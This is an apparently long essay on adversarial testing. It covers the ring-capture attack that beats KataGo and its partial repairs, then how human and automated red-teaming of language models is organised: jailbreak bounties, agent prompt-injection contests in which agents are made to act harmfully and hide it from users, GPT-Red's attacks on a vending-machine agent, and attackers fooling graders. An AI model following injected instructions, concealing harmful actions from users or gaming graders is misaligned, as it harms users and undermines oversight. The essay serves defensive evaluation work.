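In one typical game, the adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. From move 20 the adversary built a small group that looked dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the adversary surrounded the ring from the outside, which took more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found, but it didn't, and it lost the ring and the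 game.

The ring is in danger because it lies between two sets of enemy stones. KataGo has to capture the stones inside the ring or break through the ones outside before the ring runs out of liberties. A person would recognize this as a race and count each side's liberties. But KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture.

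Wu suspects that KataGo counts some of the ring's liberties several times. Such a network passes information from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network may fail to distinguish points it has already counted from new ones. It would then greatly overestimate how safe the ring is.

To check whether the shape itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to open the ring. They chose positions where this did not affect which groups could survive or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the closed ring matters, though it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

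The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing repair. The adversary itself used 600 visits a move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough, since with 50 games a measured win rate of 72% could easily reflect a true rate of 60% or 80%. But KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

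More search helps KataGo, but not enough to protect it. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits and gave it a billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five. The adversary had also learned to set traps that were harder to detect. KataGo's decisive mistake came about six moves before the capture in games at 1,600 visits, and about eight moves before it in games at 10 million.

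Training the adversary took a lot of computing for an individual, but much less than training KataGo. It used about 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day here is one day's work by a V100, a graphics processor for data centres), or about six years on a single processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues raised the estimate for KataGo, which lowers the adversary's share to 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half as much computing, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

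The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, according to the project's page *Human games*. He beat the earlier passing adversary by more than 250 points both times. The team let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. The adversary was at some disadvantage because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary often does badly even against other versions of KataGo.

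### A person learns the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and worked out a plan that he could carry out himself. He first places a small group where KataGo will want to surround it, and lets KataGo build the ring. He then surrounds the ring, and finally makes sure of the capture before KataGo has time to react. Meanwhile he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. *Human games* and the paper list these results:

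| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005 | Even games on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Handicaps of 3, 5 and 9 stones | Won every game |

Leela Zero is another open-source Go program. JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, was then the strongest bot available on KGS. Pelrine captured the ring even in the one game he lost to it, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

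In the handicap games, the bot started with extra stones on the board. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with a nine-stone head start would beat any opponent, human or machine, practically every time. Ordinary skill therefore can't explain Pelrine's win at that handicap, which shows that the attack depends little on playing well in the usual sense.

The 15 even games on KGS are better evidence of how often the attack works than the games at 100,000 visits, which are single examples. Other players have since repeated the attack, so it doesn't depend on one expert's talent. They used it against KataGo and Leela Zero, and also against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

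The attack seems to transfer between programs better when a person plays it. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine won 6 of 9 against Leela Zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and 4,096 against Pelrine. But the adversary kept predicting KataGo's moves even when playing another program, while Pelrine understood what he was trying to build and could adjust when the opponent did something different.

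The adversary had to query KataGo's network repeatedly, in about a million training games. Pelrine needed only to study some of the resulting games, without access to his opponent's network. Someone could therefore use a machine to find a weakness in an open program, learn it, and try it by hand on a program that outsiders can't inspect, such as Tencent's FineArt.

### KataGo's repairs and the attacks that followed

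Wu began to repair the weakness in mid-December 2022. He selected positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. At first, about 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from such positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found new kinds of ring.

The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Against a KataGo network released on May 17, 2023, it won about 6% of games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 games when KataGo used search. Anyone who tested the repair only with the old attack would have concluded that the repair worked.

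Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, against the repaired networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games. It still captured a ring, but now at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The repair had increased the compute the attack needed, and the team roughly guessed that a 90% win rate might take about 10,000 GPU-days.

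Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The table below shows their results with the earlier ones. The column for new training excludes the training of the older adversary from which each run started, and the last column includes it.

| KataGo network | Visits | New adversary's method | Win rate | New training (GPU-days) | Total cost, as share of KataGo's |
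|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | 4,096 | Ring | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring at the side | 47% | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 1,697 | 6% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring around a fixed shape | 65% | 1,098 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger, oblong ring | 75% | 293 | 9% |

The gift attack was new. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to capture one back. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and in the meantime one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The attack's win rate drops sharply when KataGo searches with more than about 1,000 visits.

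In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries that had beaten the December network. Three months later, the win rate of the adversary that builds a ring around a fixed shape had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. This repair worked faster than the first. But another 293 GPU-days of training produced the adversary with the larger ring, which won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

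The small amount of compute used for this last attack doesn't show that KataGo was getting easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues think the December attack took so much compute partly because its training went through many intermediate versions of KataGo, and partly because it happened to settle on a ring that was hard to improve. Each new ring attack also began with an adversary that already knew how to build rings. An attacker without one would need the total compute, including what it took to train that starting adversary.

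Wu knew of the cyclic attack by December 15, 2022, at the latest, and a new version of it still beat KataGo's May 2024 network, so the remediation lag was at least 17 months by the strict definition of a working fix. Each repair stopped the attacks that Wu had trained KataGo against. A person who has learned to defend against one ring can defend against them all, because the defender only has to capture the group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo seems to have learned particular rings rather than this general defense.

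Pelrine tried the newer attacks by hand as well, again after studying the machine's games:

- **Gift of two stones:** he beat the December 2023 network when it used a single visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.
- **Ring around a fixed shape:** he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the same network at 512 visits, and won with a move that also threatened something else.
- **Larger ring:** he beat it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

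A year of repairs had clearly made some attacks harder for a human to carry out, but choosing a better kind of ring removed most of the difficulty.

### Nine rounds of repair, and a different kind of network

KataGo's developer wants a program that plays ordinary Go well, so he devotes only a tiny share of training to these attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried a defence that put robustness first. They started with the original 2022 network and adversary and improved them in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

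At 256 visits, each repaired version soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It rarely won all of them, even though that adversary was a weak Go player that relied on one trick. The repairs also weakened KataGo's play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the version from the ninth round, though that version was still far stronger than any human.

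Three new adversaries then attacked the ninth version, and all of them captured rings. One was the last adversary in the series, and the other two had not trained against any of the intermediate versions.

| Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | New training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | – | 59% | 1,005 |
| Leaves many of its own stones open to capture | 81% | 4% | about 1,240 |
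| Passes several times at the start | 91% | 5% | 211 |

The ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training it, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much compute as training the defended program. The other two adversaries took 9% or less but had little success against deeper search. The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo some protection, especially from attackers with little compute.

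It is hard to say how much, because these training runs are unpredictable. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The two adversaries that failed at 4,096 visits had stopped improving when the team ended their training, but they might have made a similar jump with more training.

An adversary's failure to beat a system doesn't prove that the system is robust. In this series, the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly when KataGo used 16 visits or more, so the versions of KataGo they attacked looked fairly robust. But the ninth adversary beat all those versions, even at 4,096 visits. The three earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on mediocre strategies.

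Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A defender therefore needs relatively little compute to teach KataGo to stop a known attack, and far more to find enough different attacks to train on. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, and that faster ways of finding them would help.

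Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network was to blame. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this seems a plausible cause of its trouble with large rings. They therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that at 65,536 visits the program plays slightly better than the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals, although in one of its wins the opponent had agreed to avoid an opening that the program handled badly.

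The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the new transformer program at 512 visits, without having trained against it. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. In total, the adversary took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer, mainly because the team had trained the transformer only briefly. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of his later attacks. The transformer had become more vulnerable to rings as it grew stronger during training.

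Convolutional networks are therefore unlikely to be the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose the flaw in how it judges groups. They reached this explanation mostly by elimination and have not tested a strong Go program trained another way.

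### KataGo in 2026

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether the cyclic attack works on the networks people use in 2026. That month, the KataGo project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because they would first have had to adapt their software. Pelrine's win with the larger ring was against the December 2023 network, so it doesn't show that a person could beat even the May 2024 one.

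The 2024 adversaries may well fail against current networks if Wu has added their games to KataGo's training, as he did with the earlier adversaries' games. Their failure would be weak evidence of robustness, because old adversaries also failed after the repairs of 2022 and February 2024, and new ones then succeeded. KataGo in 2026 is surely far better than any human in ordinary games, but the safest assumption is that a newly trained adversary could still beat it. That assumption should not change much unless several new adversaries, with different starting points and at least as much training as the old ones, fail.

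## Organising human testing of a language model

Anyone can download KataGo, freeze a copy and attack it for as long as they like. But the most capable language models run on their vendors' servers, so a serious test usually needs the vendor's cooperation. The organiser chooses the testers, decides what they can see and how often they can try, and defines success. These choices affect what the test can find, so two tests of the same model can reach opposite conclusions.

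### Who does the testing

A company's own staff can start testing earliest, while the model is unfinished, and they know where its safeguards are likely to be weak, but they may also share the assumptions of the people who built it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that people testing the speech mode of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, noticed that it sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it. It would be hard to write a test for this failure before anyone knew it could happen.

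Invited experts matter most when recognising a dangerous answer takes specialist knowledge. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of summer 2026, specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned it about biology that could be used to help or harm, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for these tests, and the specialists used a variant of the model that was not trained to refuse. This is a good way to find out what the model could do for someone who had already got past every safeguard, but it doesn't measure how hard the safeguards are to get past.

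A small group of testers may also, by chance, include nobody who can succeed. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 217 of the 504 people who registered took part. About 98% of the players solved the first of the 11 challenges, but only about 34% solved the last. Three players picked at random would all have failed the last challenge about 29% of the time. A public challenge reduces this risk by bringing in many people, although most of them will be less skilled than invited experts.

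Government testers can use experience from one vendor when testing another. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, has tested safeguards at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An organiser can also combine several kinds of tester, as Anthropic did for a newer version of its safety classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit their own red-teamers, the bounty company HackerOne, UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI.

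### What testers can see, and how often they can try

Testers with ordinary user access see only what the product shows them, so they may not know whether the model or a classifier stopped an attempt. OpenAI gave outside testers much more information in the weeks before the general release of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming firms could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. UK AISI had the same information, plus the exact wording of the policy that the monitor enforces.

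UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. An outsider without the testers' extra access would probably have needed longer, but the tests can't measure how much longer. Extra access partly makes up for the short time testers have before a release, since an attacker can continue for months afterwards. An organiser that wants to find and fix as many weaknesses as possible should give testers all the information it can. To estimate how long an ordinary attacker would need, it should give some testers only ordinary access.

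Organisers sometimes remove safeguards as well. In the 2026 agent competition described below, the organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. This made it easier to compare the models themselves, but a company that uses one of them with its filters on can't use the results to estimate its own risk.

The number of attempts testers are allowed can change the result substantially. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an AI agent competition, tested 19 models against a selection of participants' attacks. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models did so in nearly all of them. This is roughly what simple probability predicts. If tries are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a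 99% chance in a hundred.

Vendors can limit attempts by suspending users who repeatedly ask for prohibited help. Test participants usually don't face suspension, so in this respect a test is easier than a real attack. Recording every attempt and reporting success after one, ten and a hundred tries seems better than choosing one limit in advance, because readers can then use the number that fits the attacker they are worried about.

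### What counts as success, and what it pays

A single prohibited answer may not matter much, although it is the easiest result to count. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the effort would grow rapidly for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one. It therefore asked the private firms to look for universal jailbreaks. To qualify initially, a jailbreak had to produce output that OpenAI's own rubrics defined as prohibited on several examples. OpenAI then tried the qualifying jailbreaks on longer tasks, because an attack can get past the safeguards but leave the model too impaired to do useful work.

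The way organisers award prizes affects where participants spend their time. The 2025 agent competition offered prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Prizes for total successes draw people towards weak models and easy scenarios, where successes come quickly, while first-break prizes make the hardest targets worth attempting. With a prize pool of $171,800 and more than 62,000 successes, the average success earned less than $3, although the prizes were not spread evenly. In the bounty described below, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one universal jailbreak, which makes sense if only universal jailbreaks are important enough to pay for.

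The organiser must also decide whether to freeze the system during testing. OpenAI kept improving GPT-5.6's safeguards while the four firms tested them. That was reasonable shortly before a release, but it makes the results harder to attribute to one version. SecureBio received several versions of the model and reported results on the one OpenAI said was representative of the launch version. Testing in rounds, and repairing the system only between them, would keep most of the benefit of quick repairs and still show which version each result belongs to.

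### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers, which are safety classifiers, using a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. The company first tested a prototype in a private bounty. Testers received ten prohibited questions and had to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all of them. By Anthropic's account, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none of them succeeded.

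In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a prohibited question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, and estimated the total effort at about 3,700 hours. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered fully universal.

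Participants spent similar amounts of time on the two exercises, averaging about 16 hours each in the bounty and 11 in the demonstration, but the results were very different. The reason is unclear because several things changed at once. The prototype refused many harmless requests, and Anthropic made the newer version less restrictive. The demonstration also attracted different people and used different questions. If Anthropic had run only the bounty, the classifiers would have looked considerably stronger than they did a week into the demonstration.

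Passing every level is a weaker achievement than finding a universal jailbreak, since a participant can use a different trick for each question. A series of levels is still useful because it shows how far participants got even if they didn't pass every level, whereas a bounty that pays only for complete success may show only that nobody won.

Somebody has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to count as a success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes instructions for an automated grader that compares each answer with a list of topics a comprehensive answer would cover, and checks that it covers at least a set number of them. The grader also considers whether the answer shows technical understanding and offers concrete steps, so a vague answer shouldn't pass just because the model didn't refuse. The threshold is a judgement, and a lower one would turn some failed attempts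 into successes even though the model's answers were the same.

### Two competitions with AI agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as read email, edit files or make purchases. Agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies instructions that make the agent break its operator's rules. The attacker may type the instructions directly or put them in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The second method, called indirect prompt injection, is more worrying for most users because the attacker doesn't need access to their conversation.

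Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held a large agent competition with UK AISI from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors, so some of the prize money came from companies whose models were targets. Experts from the British and American government institutes were judges. Participants attacked anonymous models in simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare, and the organisers added new scenarios each week.

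*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants broke each of the 22 models in every scenario they tried it on. Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones (27.1% against 5.7%). Organisers added OpenAI's o3 after participants had spent weeks practising on the other models, which may have inflated its failure rate, according to the paper. Organisers who want to rank models should therefore introduce them all on the same day.

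Gray Swan also ran the largest comparable competition with results published in 2026, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants had the harder task of making an agent do something harmful and keeping its final message from revealing this to the user. The contest lasted three weeks and covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen.

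| | 2025 competition | 2026 publication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The 2025 contest had more than six times as many attempts as the newer one. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) claims only that the newer one was the largest indirect prompt injection contest with a dual objective. Gray Swan has since held more rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bounty, which Reflection is co-sponsoring, as the largest and most realistic challenge to date. The security company CrowdStrike has announced a contest with a $100,000 prize pool in *Agents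 of Chaos* (2026). These larger prize pools may attract better attackers, but there are no results yet to compare.

The similar success rates in the table don't show that models stayed equally vulnerable, because the later contest had newer models and required concealment, which makes success harder. The rates also depend on whether the organisers count sessions, attempts or submissions. The report on the 2025 contest gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, apparently per session, and a session can include many attempts. In the later contest, participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for grading. Successes made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Comparing the first contest's 12.7% with the second's 3.2% would therefore suggest a large improvement that comes mostly from counting differently.

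Differences between models in the same contest are more reliable. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, and against Opus in 13. The organisers gave each model a random name for each participant, so that people could not seek out famous models or avoid those with a reputation for being difficult. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people. If Opus did too, each person made an average of only about 80 attempts against it, spread over many scenarios.

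Without four of its participants, the contest would have missed some of its most important findings. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for families that worked across models and scenarios with only small changes in wording. The largest family had 63 attacks, all written by one participant, and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three families also came from a single participant.

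Directing skilled testers towards the most robust model also seems worthwhile. When the team reran successful attacks on other models, those that had broken Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the target, while those that had broken the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A tester who breaks the most robust model may therefore learn about weaknesses in the others too, whereas many successes against an easier model may be of little use elsewhere.

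### Searching by machine

Automated attackers used to be a poor substitute for people. OpenAI wrote in earlier work that they tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that didn't work. By 2026 it was using far more computing power on them, including more than 700,000 GPU-hours (counted as hours on an A100, a common data-centre processor) to search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. That is about 80 years on a single processor, or 13 times the processor-hours used to train the first ring-building adversary against KataGo, which was trained on slower chips.

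OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in the first internal campaign. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the jailbreak's success rate fell to zero.

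That zero applies only to the best attack the search had found. People at UK AISI found universal jailbreaks that allowed long cybersecurity tasks and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, and the institute expects further testing to find more like them. This is the clearest evidence that skilled people can still find attacks that a very large automated search misses. It isn't a controlled comparison, because UK AISI could see inside the safeguards and the system changed between rounds. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of person-hours, so nobody can work out which method found more for the money.

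Prompt injection provides evidence in the other direction. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, using self-play, the method by which KataGo learned Go. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes the training, which works roughly as follows:

1. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting an agent to reveal private data. It sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again.
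2. It earns a reward when it causes a valid failure.
3. The defending models earn a reward when they resist the attack and still complete their original task. If they earned it for resisting alone, they could learn to refuse everything.
4. Both sides learn at the same time, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks as the defenders improve.

Unlike the adversaries that attacked KataGo, GPT-Red trained against a variety of defenders, which should teach it to attack models in general. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the system works on models and settings not used in its training, and that the training used as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this kind. In one test, the system practised in simulation and then attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to 50 cents and cancelling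 another customer's order.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a comparison between GPT-Red and human red-teamers on a copy of Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios it had not trained on and found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

The difference is large, but the conditions favoured GPT-Red over the human attackers. GPT-5.1 joined the original contest only for its second main wave and received fewer attempts than any other model. The people attacking it did not know which model it was and had a dozen others to choose from. GPT-Red had already had an enormous amount of practice against OpenAI's own models. A fairer comparison would give good human attackers several weeks with GPT-5.1 alone. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for safety reasons, so outsiders can't run this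 comparison.

GPT-Red's main advantage seems to be persistence. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work". Once it has an attack, it tries many versions to see which is most effective. People get bored with this work, and contest participants have other targets to move on to.

GPT-Red's originality is harder to judge. OpenAI's researchers say that it discovered a type of attack new to them. But Dziemian and colleagues list a type with the same name among the 27 strategies in their contest, where it had the highest success rate, and participants in the 2025 competition had already used something similar. GPT-Red probably rediscovered an idea some people already knew and made it work much better. Its version fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, while the contest's participants succeeded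 in 4.3% of their attempts with that type of attack, averaged over all the models. The settings differed, so the ratio between these figures means little, but the large gap fits Hunn's description.

GPT-Red is strong at prompt injection, but we can't infer from this how well it would find universal jailbreaks, as UK AISI's testers did. A program also needs a goal and some way to recognise success. It may search for a known kind of failure more thoroughly than any person could, but nobody would have thought to reward it for finding an unexpected one, such as a model copying a user's voice.

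### Prompts that the developer already knows

Running a fixed list of old attacks is the cheapest way to test a model, but the results soon become misleading. On OpenAI's benchmark of known prompt injections against connectors (links between a model and outside services such as email), GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of attacks, GPT-5.2 97.1% and GPT-5.5 100.0%. Yet Wallace says that GPT-Red "reliably breaks" OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5, so a model that resists every old attack can still be seriously vulnerable to new ones.

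If developers have trained a model on old attacks, either deliberately or because the attacks have become public, a test that reuses those attacks mainly measures whether the model recognises them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes a related argument that human competitions become more informative as models get better at resisting known attacks, because people can adapt to the particular model they are testing.

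An adaptive attacker can also become a weaker test once a model has trained against it. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models since GPT-5.3, and Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is real progress against a strong attacker, but it may not carry over to attackers that the model hasn't trained against. KataGo's repairs, for example, worked much better against old adversaries than against new ones. Testing GPT-5.6 with an attacker that wasn't used in its training, or with people who knew about that training, would provide better evidence.

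The choice of prompts affects how strong a model's safeguards appear, even when nobody has trained on those prompts. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases in the company's own evaluation set. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested the model on a different set and found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts. Part of the gap between OpenAI's and SecureBio's results may come from disagreement over what is high-risk, since a model can answer a question that SecureBio thinks it should refuse and still follow OpenAI's policy.

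### Mistakes in grading

Large contests produce too many answers for people to read, so programs do most of the grading. In the 2026 contest, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, which is a fairly objective test. A language model then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and every score had to exceed 7 for the attack to count. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on experience from earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data.

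Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in a thousand as harmful. This hardly changes the measured failure rate of a model that fails 10% of the time. But if testers make 1,000 attempts to find out whether the model can be broken at all, there is a 63% chance that the grader will report at least one false success. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its jailbreak evaluation, where a good score at a high number of attempts requires both the model and the grader to withstand every attack. It calls those results "directional rather than definitive".

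A program trained to attack may also learn to fool the grader, because false successes earn the same reward as real ones. OpenAI revised the grading of its direct prompt injection tests partly to make this harder. Human participants paid for each success have a similar incentive. In the 2025 competition they could appeal to human experts, but people usually appeal only when the grader rejects their attack. Only the vendor has a reason to contest a false success. The organisers did apply a stricter automated grader before reusing the attacks as a benchmark.

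A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated. The 2026 contest graded each submission on a single run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works half the time is still dangerous because an attacker can repeat it, but one that works only once in a hundred tries is closer to luck than to an exploit. Organisers could rerun each winning attack ten or twenty times before paying for it, which would cost little compared with the testers' time.

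### Too little time with the system

As in the Dota 2 Arena, a large total such as 271,588 attempts or 3,700 hours can come from many people who each had little time. The average participant in Anthropic's demonstration spent about 11 hours on it, and many probably spent much less. Eleven hours is enough to try ideas that worked elsewhere, but perhaps not enough to understand unfamiliar safeguards and develop a new attack. OpenAI preferred firms that had worked on several of its earlier models, partly because those firms didn't have to start from scratch each time.

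Participants in the 2026 contest also showed no sign of running out of attacks. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end, so participants had probably not found most of the weaknesses when the three weeks ended. A longer contest would probably have broken Claude Opus 4.5 in more than 13 scenarios. Organisers could keep part of the prize money for an extension and invite the most successful participants to continue against the models that held up best.

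## Measuring how soon failures are found, and reading a test that finds none

Participants in the 2026 agent contest were still finding new attacks when their three weeks ended. Other tests end without a successful attack, but the system may still have weaknesses. How much such a result rules out depends on how many attempts people made and how similar those attempts were.

### The chance of at least one success

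Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the attempts before it. All of *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

On average, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts. The actual number varies widely, and if *p* is small, it has about a 37% chance of exceeding the average.

In the OpenAI Five Arena, people won 42 of 7,257 games, or 0.58%. If people had the same chance of winning every game, their first win would have taken about 173 games on average, and the chance of it taking as long as it did, 459 games, would have been about 7%. This weakly suggests that players did worse at first than they did later.

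The assumption of equal risk is badly wrong for the team that won ten games. At 0.58% per game, the chance of winning ten specific games is 0.0058¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²³. Leaving out the abandoned games raises the win rate to 1.0% and the chance to about 10⁻²⁰.

It isn't clear whether the ten wins came in a row, but this hardly affects the argument. The Arena was open for about 78 hours, so a team would have had to start a game every 47 minutes, day and night, to play 100. Even then, with a 1.0% win rate, the chance of ten or more wins is about one in 11 million.

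Either this team was far better than most from the start, or it had learned a method that worked. The order of its results would help show which, because a strong team would win at a similar rate throughout, while a team that discovered an exploit would lose for a while and then win most of its games. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative play could consistently exploit the program, so one team's ten wins matter more to their question than the overall success rate.

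Averages hide this kind of difference between testers. Suppose one tester in a hundred can break a system in half of their attempts, and the others never can. The average success rate is 0.5%. If 100 randomly chosen people make one attempt each, the formula correctly gives a 39% chance of at least one success. If one randomly chosen person makes 100 attempts, the formula still gives 39%, but the true chance is only 1%, because 99 in 100 people can never break the system. A crowd's success rate therefore can't predict what one determined person will achieve, and it may be too high or too low.

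### What a clean test rules out

When nobody succeeds, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The usual way to find an upper limit is to ask which success rates would make a clean result very unlikely. With a 5% cut-off, the limit is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

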